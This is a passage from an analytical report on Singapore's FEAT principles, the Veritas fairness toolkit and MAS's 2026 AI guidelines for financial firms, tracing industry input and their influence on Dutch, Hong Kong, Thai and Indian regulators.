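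MAS can fairly answer that it needed the industry's knowledge. Banks know what data they hold, how their models fail and which checks their staff can carry out, and a regulator working alone could easily write rules that banks couldn't follow. MAS also kept the final decision on the 2026 guidelines. The industry's influence on them therefore depends partly on what MAS changed after the consultation.

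In its letter, ASIFMA did not object to the 12-month transition, provided that MAS supplied checklists and templates, but it recommended considering a phased or longer timetable. MAS then gave firms a second year for life cycle controls and capability. ASIFMA had also suggested phasing in the AI inventory, but that probably falls under the earlier date.

MAS seems to have conceded much less on vendors. CNA reported that the final guidelines also cover AI that third parties operate, which appears broader than the limit to purchased AI that most firms wanted. The industry may therefore have gained more time but not a narrower scope. These are only two requests from one trade body, and other respondents may have asked for the same things, but they do not suggest that MAS simply adopted the industry's preferences.

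### Principles older than generative AI

MAS wrote FEAT four years before ChatGPT appeared, and the MindForge consortium found most of the principles hard to apply to generative AI. This difficulty may have mattered little at first, because banks were still at an early stage of using generative AI when MAS reviewed them in mid-2024. They were focusing on tools to help staff rather than applications that deal directly with customers.

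Detailed rules may age even faster than principles. ASIFMA complained that the draft guidelines mentioned AI agents but still seemed to rely on assumptions from traditional machine learning. It objected to their naming particular types of processor, and said it was unrealistic to reproduce a model's exact results, especially if the model keeps updating. It also asked when MAS would expect a "kill switch" that disables a system immediately, since some systems may not allow one. A principle that firms remain accountable for AI they buy does not depend on any of these details.

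MAS can revise its guidance without waiting for Parliament. The statutory provision reproduced in LawPlayer's *Section 165 — Codes, guidelines, etc., by Authority* allows it to amend or revoke guidelines at any time, although MAS may have issued the AI guidelines under a different power. But MAS does not seem to have adopted the MindForge consortium's 2023 suggestion that FEAT's first fairness principle should cover a system's whole life.

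Durable wording also does little for enforcement if nobody can test whether a firm has complied. A bank can agree that its chatbot should not systematically disadvantage anyone and still have no accepted way to measure this. With a loan model, it can compare approvals. But a chatbot might give some customers vaguer advice than others, and the bank would have to decide what counts as worse advice before it could measure the difference. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, an article on the draft guidelines, described MAS as moving from high-level principles towards "clearly articulated standards". That is true of governance and documentation, but ASIFMA's questions suggest that the draft had not yet set clear standards for fairness.

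### What outsiders can check

FEAT does not call for firms to publish their fairness assessments. Firms have commercial and privacy reasons not to, and a published assessment could help fraudsters get past a model. MAS can still supervise banks because it can examine the assessments itself. But customers, researchers and journalists can't tell whether banks follow the principles, or whether MAS is strict with those that don't.

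MAS could fix part of this without identifying any firm. It could publish how many banks it reviewed, how many had assessed the fairness of their credit models, and how many had changed a model as a result. The 2024 information paper gives none of these figures.

The main evidence of uptake is MAS's finding that most of the banks it reviewed formally assessed fairness where AI could significantly affect individuals. This does not show that FEAT caused the practice. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* states that the scope of the assessments varied with the "rules, regulations or expectations applicable to the bank". Its examples are FEAT and principles that the Dutch and Hong Kong authorities issued in 2019. A bank operating in both Singapore and Hong Kong might design one assessment to satisfy both regulators, and it might have done much the same without FEAT.

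Better evidence would come from comparing what banks did before and after November 2018, or from studying firms that operate only in Singapore and answer to no foreign regulator. MAS's review did neither. Membership of the Veritas and MindForge consortia is not conclusive either, because a bank can help write a method without using it on its own loans.

The review offers weak evidence that firms follow voluntary principles most readily when they would benefit anyway. All the banks had added explainability to their development standards, but only most of them formally assessed fairness in the relevant cases. Explainability helps a bank immediately, because developers who can see which inputs drive a model are more likely to notice that it has learned noise from its training data. A fairness assessment may instead lead the bank to give up some accuracy or revenue. The comparison is loose, however,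 since a written standard is easier to adopt than an assessment is to carry out.

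## Influence on other regulators

Regulators outside Singapore had no duty to follow MAS, so any that borrowed from FEAT or Veritas presumably found them useful. The best evidence of borrowing is a regulator's statement that it drew on them. A regulator that only cites them among other examples knew about them but may not have used them. Similar wording is even weaker evidence, because many bodies were writing AI principles at the same time.

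Of the Dutch, Indian, Thai and Hong Kong regulators, only the Dutch central bank clearly drew on FEAT. A committee of India's central bank cited both FEAT and Veritas, and Thailand's central bank seems to have pointed firms to FEAT. Hong Kong's principles resemble FEAT but do not mention it. None of the four regulators' documents is a law.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank) and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority each issued a set of principles in 2019 that MAS described as "similar" to FEAT in its 2024 information paper *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. MAS did not claim to have influenced either.

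DNB published its principles on 25 July 2019, eight months after FEAT, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DNB publishes general principles for the use of AI* (2019). The 17 principles fall under six headings: soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency (SAFEST). Van der Burgt (2019) wrote in a footnote to *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector* that these headings "are partly inspired by the 'FEAT principles'", which he attributed to MAS.

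SAFEST seems to be partly based on FEAT, since it has all four of FEAT's headings and adds soundness and skills. DNB said its main concern was soundness, meaning that AI should be reliable, behave predictably and operate within the rules. Under skills, it wanted staff at every level, including the board, to understand the AI they work with.

SAFEST also shares some of FEAT's details. Under both, anyone reviewing a decision should consider "verified and relevant supplementary data provided by customers", a provision so specific that two regulators are unlikely to have come up with it independently. SAFEST makes the board accountable for AI that the firm gets from outside, much as FEAT holds firms accountable for vendors' models.

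DNB also departed from FEAT by asking firms to write an ethical code for their use of AI, whereas FEAT relies on whatever code a firm already has. But DNB's transparency principles are mostly about explaining AI within the firm and to reviewers. Unlike FEAT, they do not call for firms to tell customers proactively that they use AI.

In its fairness principles, DNB wanted each firm to define fairness for itself, turn the definition into measures such as false positive rates, and demonstrate that its systems meet that definition. This is close to the Veritas method, in which a system's owners state what fairness requires and supply evidence. But DNB published SAFEST almost four months before MAS announced Veritas, so it cannot have taken the idea from Veritas. The Veritas teams might have taken it from DNB, but there is no sign that they did.

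DNB presented the non-binding SAFEST principles as a preliminary view in a discussion paper and invited comments until 18 October 2019. It was still using them three years later. Engbers (2022), in *Meer ruimte voor innovatie* ("More room for innovation"), set out DNB's plan to develop the three most important principles with the industry, the Dutch markets regulator and the data protection authority. Engbers noted that there was still no clear legal framework for AI.

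### Hong Kong

The HKMA sent banks two circulars on AI in November 2019. The first, *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, contains 12 principles. The HKMA said it had considered sound industry practice and "similar principles formulated by leading overseas authorities" when developing them, but it did not name the authorities. MAS, whose FEAT principles had been public for a year, is an obvious candidate, and DNB is another.

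One of the 12 principles covers ethics, fairness and transparency together. Most of the others concern risk controls, such as data quality, model validation, audit logs, cybersecurity and contingency plans. In their organisation, the principles look more like the 2024 information paper than like FEAT.

HKMA's second circular, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019), came four days later. Its four headings are the ones MAS listed when it called Hong Kong's principles similar. The circular names feedback from the banking industry and OECD guidance on protecting financial consumers in the digital age as its sources, but does not mention MAS.

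| Subject | FEAT (November 2018) | SAFEST (July 2019) | HKMA consumer circular (November 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Accountability | Heading | Heading | Heading, with governance |
| Transparency | Heading | Heading | Heading, with disclosure |
| Ethics | Heading | Heading | No heading, but mentioned under governance and fairness |
| Soundness | No heading, but accuracy comes under fairness | Heading | No heading, but validation comes under governance |
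| Skills | No heading | Heading | No heading |
| Data privacy | No heading | No heading, but data protection law comes under soundness | Heading |

The HKMA's provisions for customers are closer to FEAT than its headings are. Hong Kong's banks should let customers ask about an AI decision and request a review. On request, and where appropriate, they should also explain what data they used and how the model affected the decision. Banks need not explain systems that detect fraud or money laundering, an exception that is not among FEAT's principles. The HKMA also wanted banks to tell customers about AI and its risks before providing a service.

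The HKMA may have taken some of this from MAS without saying so, but it also had a local source. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published an ethical framework for using data in October 2018, a month before FEAT, and in 2019 the HKMA encouraged banks to adopt it, as the lawyers Cassidy, Birch and colleagues (2019) reported. The consumer circular refers banks to that framework by name.

Resemblance to FEAT is a poor guide to its influence, because many regulators published AI principles at around the same time. In *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a set of slides from MAS's AI office, Li listed principles and frameworks that followed FEAT within about a year, from another Singapore agency, Japan, the EU, the OECD, China, Hong Kong and Australia. Li's timeline starts with FEAT, so everything after it looks like a response. Cassidy and colleagues instead treated MAS's principles as one example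 of a "global trend". By late 2019, a regulator could hardly have written AI principles without mentioning fairness, accountability and transparency, whether or not it had read FEAT.

Hong Kong's later guidance shows no sign of drawing on Singapore's. HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extended the four headings to generative AI, nine months after the MindForge consortium published its risk framework on the same subject. The HKMA referred banks only to guidance from Hong Kong. It also added a provision that FEAT lacks, under which a bank first using generative AI with customers should let them opt out as far as practicable, or at least ask for a review.

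The HKMA gave its principles firmer status than MAS gave FEAT in 2018. FEAT was explicitly voluntary, whereas the HKMA said banks "are expected to take these principles into account", which makes them supervisory expectations. Both regulators let firms apply their principles in proportion to risk.

### Thailand and India

The Bank of Thailand opened a consultation on AI risk guidelines in June 2025 and issued the final version on 12 September. According to *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers*, by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, a financial firm's AI policies should align with recognised frameworks for responsible AI, "such as the FEAT principles". Tilleke & Gibbins had described the draft as asking firms to set up their governance to uphold the FEAT principles.

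This is better evidence than Hong Kong's similar headings, because FEAT names a particular set of principles, not AI ethics in general. The acronym might be the lawyers' own shorthand, but Digital Policy Alert's *Bank of Thailand policy on risk management* gives the four principles in the same order, which suggests that at least the order came from the Bank. The Bank probably took the label from Singapore, directly or through someone else's summary. This evidence is still weaker than the Dutch footnote, in which DNB acknowledged MAS's influence.

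The Bank of Thailand may have needed the FEAT label more than the ideas behind it. An earlier guideline from its technology risk department already had headings on fairness and accountability, according to an article on Mondaq. The Bank's 2025 guidelines cannot have copied MAS's guidelines on AI risk, because MAS published its draft two months later. The Thai guidelines are voluntary, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025).

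In August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, published the *FREE-AI Committee Report*, which contains a committee's proposals for responsible AI in finance. The report groups Singapore with the US and the UK as countries that rely on guidance, and notes that Singapore has issued "the Veritas Toolkit and the FEAT (Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency) principles". It also describes other approaches, including the EU's AI Act and China's laws on particular types of AI. It does not say that the committee modelled its proposals on any of these approaches.

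The committee wrote seven principles of its own, which it called sutras. Two of them, on fairness and accountability, correspond to FEAT headings, and a third, "Understandable by Design", covers much of transparency. Others have no counterpart in FEAT, including "Innovation over Restraint", under which responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all other things being equal.

The committee's last recommendation looks much more like Veritas. The committee proposed a toolkit that financial firms could use to test their AI for fairness, transparency, accountability and robustness. The tools would be open-source and voluntary, and an industry body or a consortium of financial firms could develop and maintain them.

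The Reserve Bank of India report does not credit Veritas for it, though. The committee gave four examples of existing toolkits, from Infosys, the Indian technology association NASSCOM, IBM and Microsoft. It did not include Veritas, which it had mentioned a few pages earlier.

The committee could also have heard about Veritas from the people it consulted. It met Accenture, a main developer of the Veritas Toolkit, and its secretariat spoke to HSBC and Standard Chartered, which had both worked on the Veritas methods. But the committee also met Infosys and Microsoft, which make two of the toolkits it named, so it had other models to draw on. India can be grouped with the regulators that cited MAS's work. Some signs suggest that MAS influenced it further, but they don't prove it. The committee's recommendations do not bind firms unless a regulator adopts them.

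### International surveys

International bodies have helped to make FEAT known. The ITU reprints all fourteen principles in a general report on consumer protection and privacy, whose readers include regulators who might never have looked at MAS's website. The OECD also lists FEAT in its database of AI policies. These bodies evidently thought FEAT was a useful example, but regulators who read about it need not follow it.

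Broader surveys make it harder to trace influence to any one country. World Commerce Review's *Regulating AI in the financial sector* identifies reliability or soundness, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics as common themes in AI guidance from national and international authorities. These include all four of FEAT's headings, as well as soundness, which DNB put first and FEAT did not use as a heading. Later regulators could have taken the whole list from the OECD, the EU or each other.

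### Veritas outside Singapore

There is less evidence for the spread of the Veritas method or software than for the spread of the principles. DNB and the HKMA wrote their 2019 principles before MAS announced Veritas, the HKMA only days before. The HKMA's 2024 circular did not mention the toolkit. India's committee knew about the toolkit but proposed that India develop its own.

Foreign firms played a large part in building Veritas. In its February 2022 announcement, MAS said the reinsurer Swiss Re had worked with Accenture to refine the fairness method and apply it to insurance underwriting. The French insurer AXA worked on ethics and accountability with UOB and Accenture. HSBC and Standard Chartered developed the transparency method with Truera, an AI company, and tested it on credit scoring and customer marketing.

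Any of these firms could have taken the methods back to its head office and used them in other countries without a regulator asking it to. That may be the most plausible way for Veritas to have spread, since a multinational has good reason to test its models the same way everywhere. But MAS reported only what the firms built and which uses they tried it on, not whether any of them used the methods outside Singapore. Download figures would not settle the matter either, because a developer can download a toolkit and never run it on a real loan model.

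The clearest uptake beyond MAS was in Singapore itself. In the same announcement, MAS said it was working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission to include the Veritas toolkit in the Commission's "Trustworthy AI testing framework". This appears to be the framework now called AI Verify, which is meant for any industry. Developers have since turned the toolkit into an AI Verify plug-in.

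Veritas could also spread abroad through AI Verify, since a foreign company that uses that framework can add the Veritas plug-in. The plug-in would provide the software's calculations, but not the method's questions or its independent assessor.
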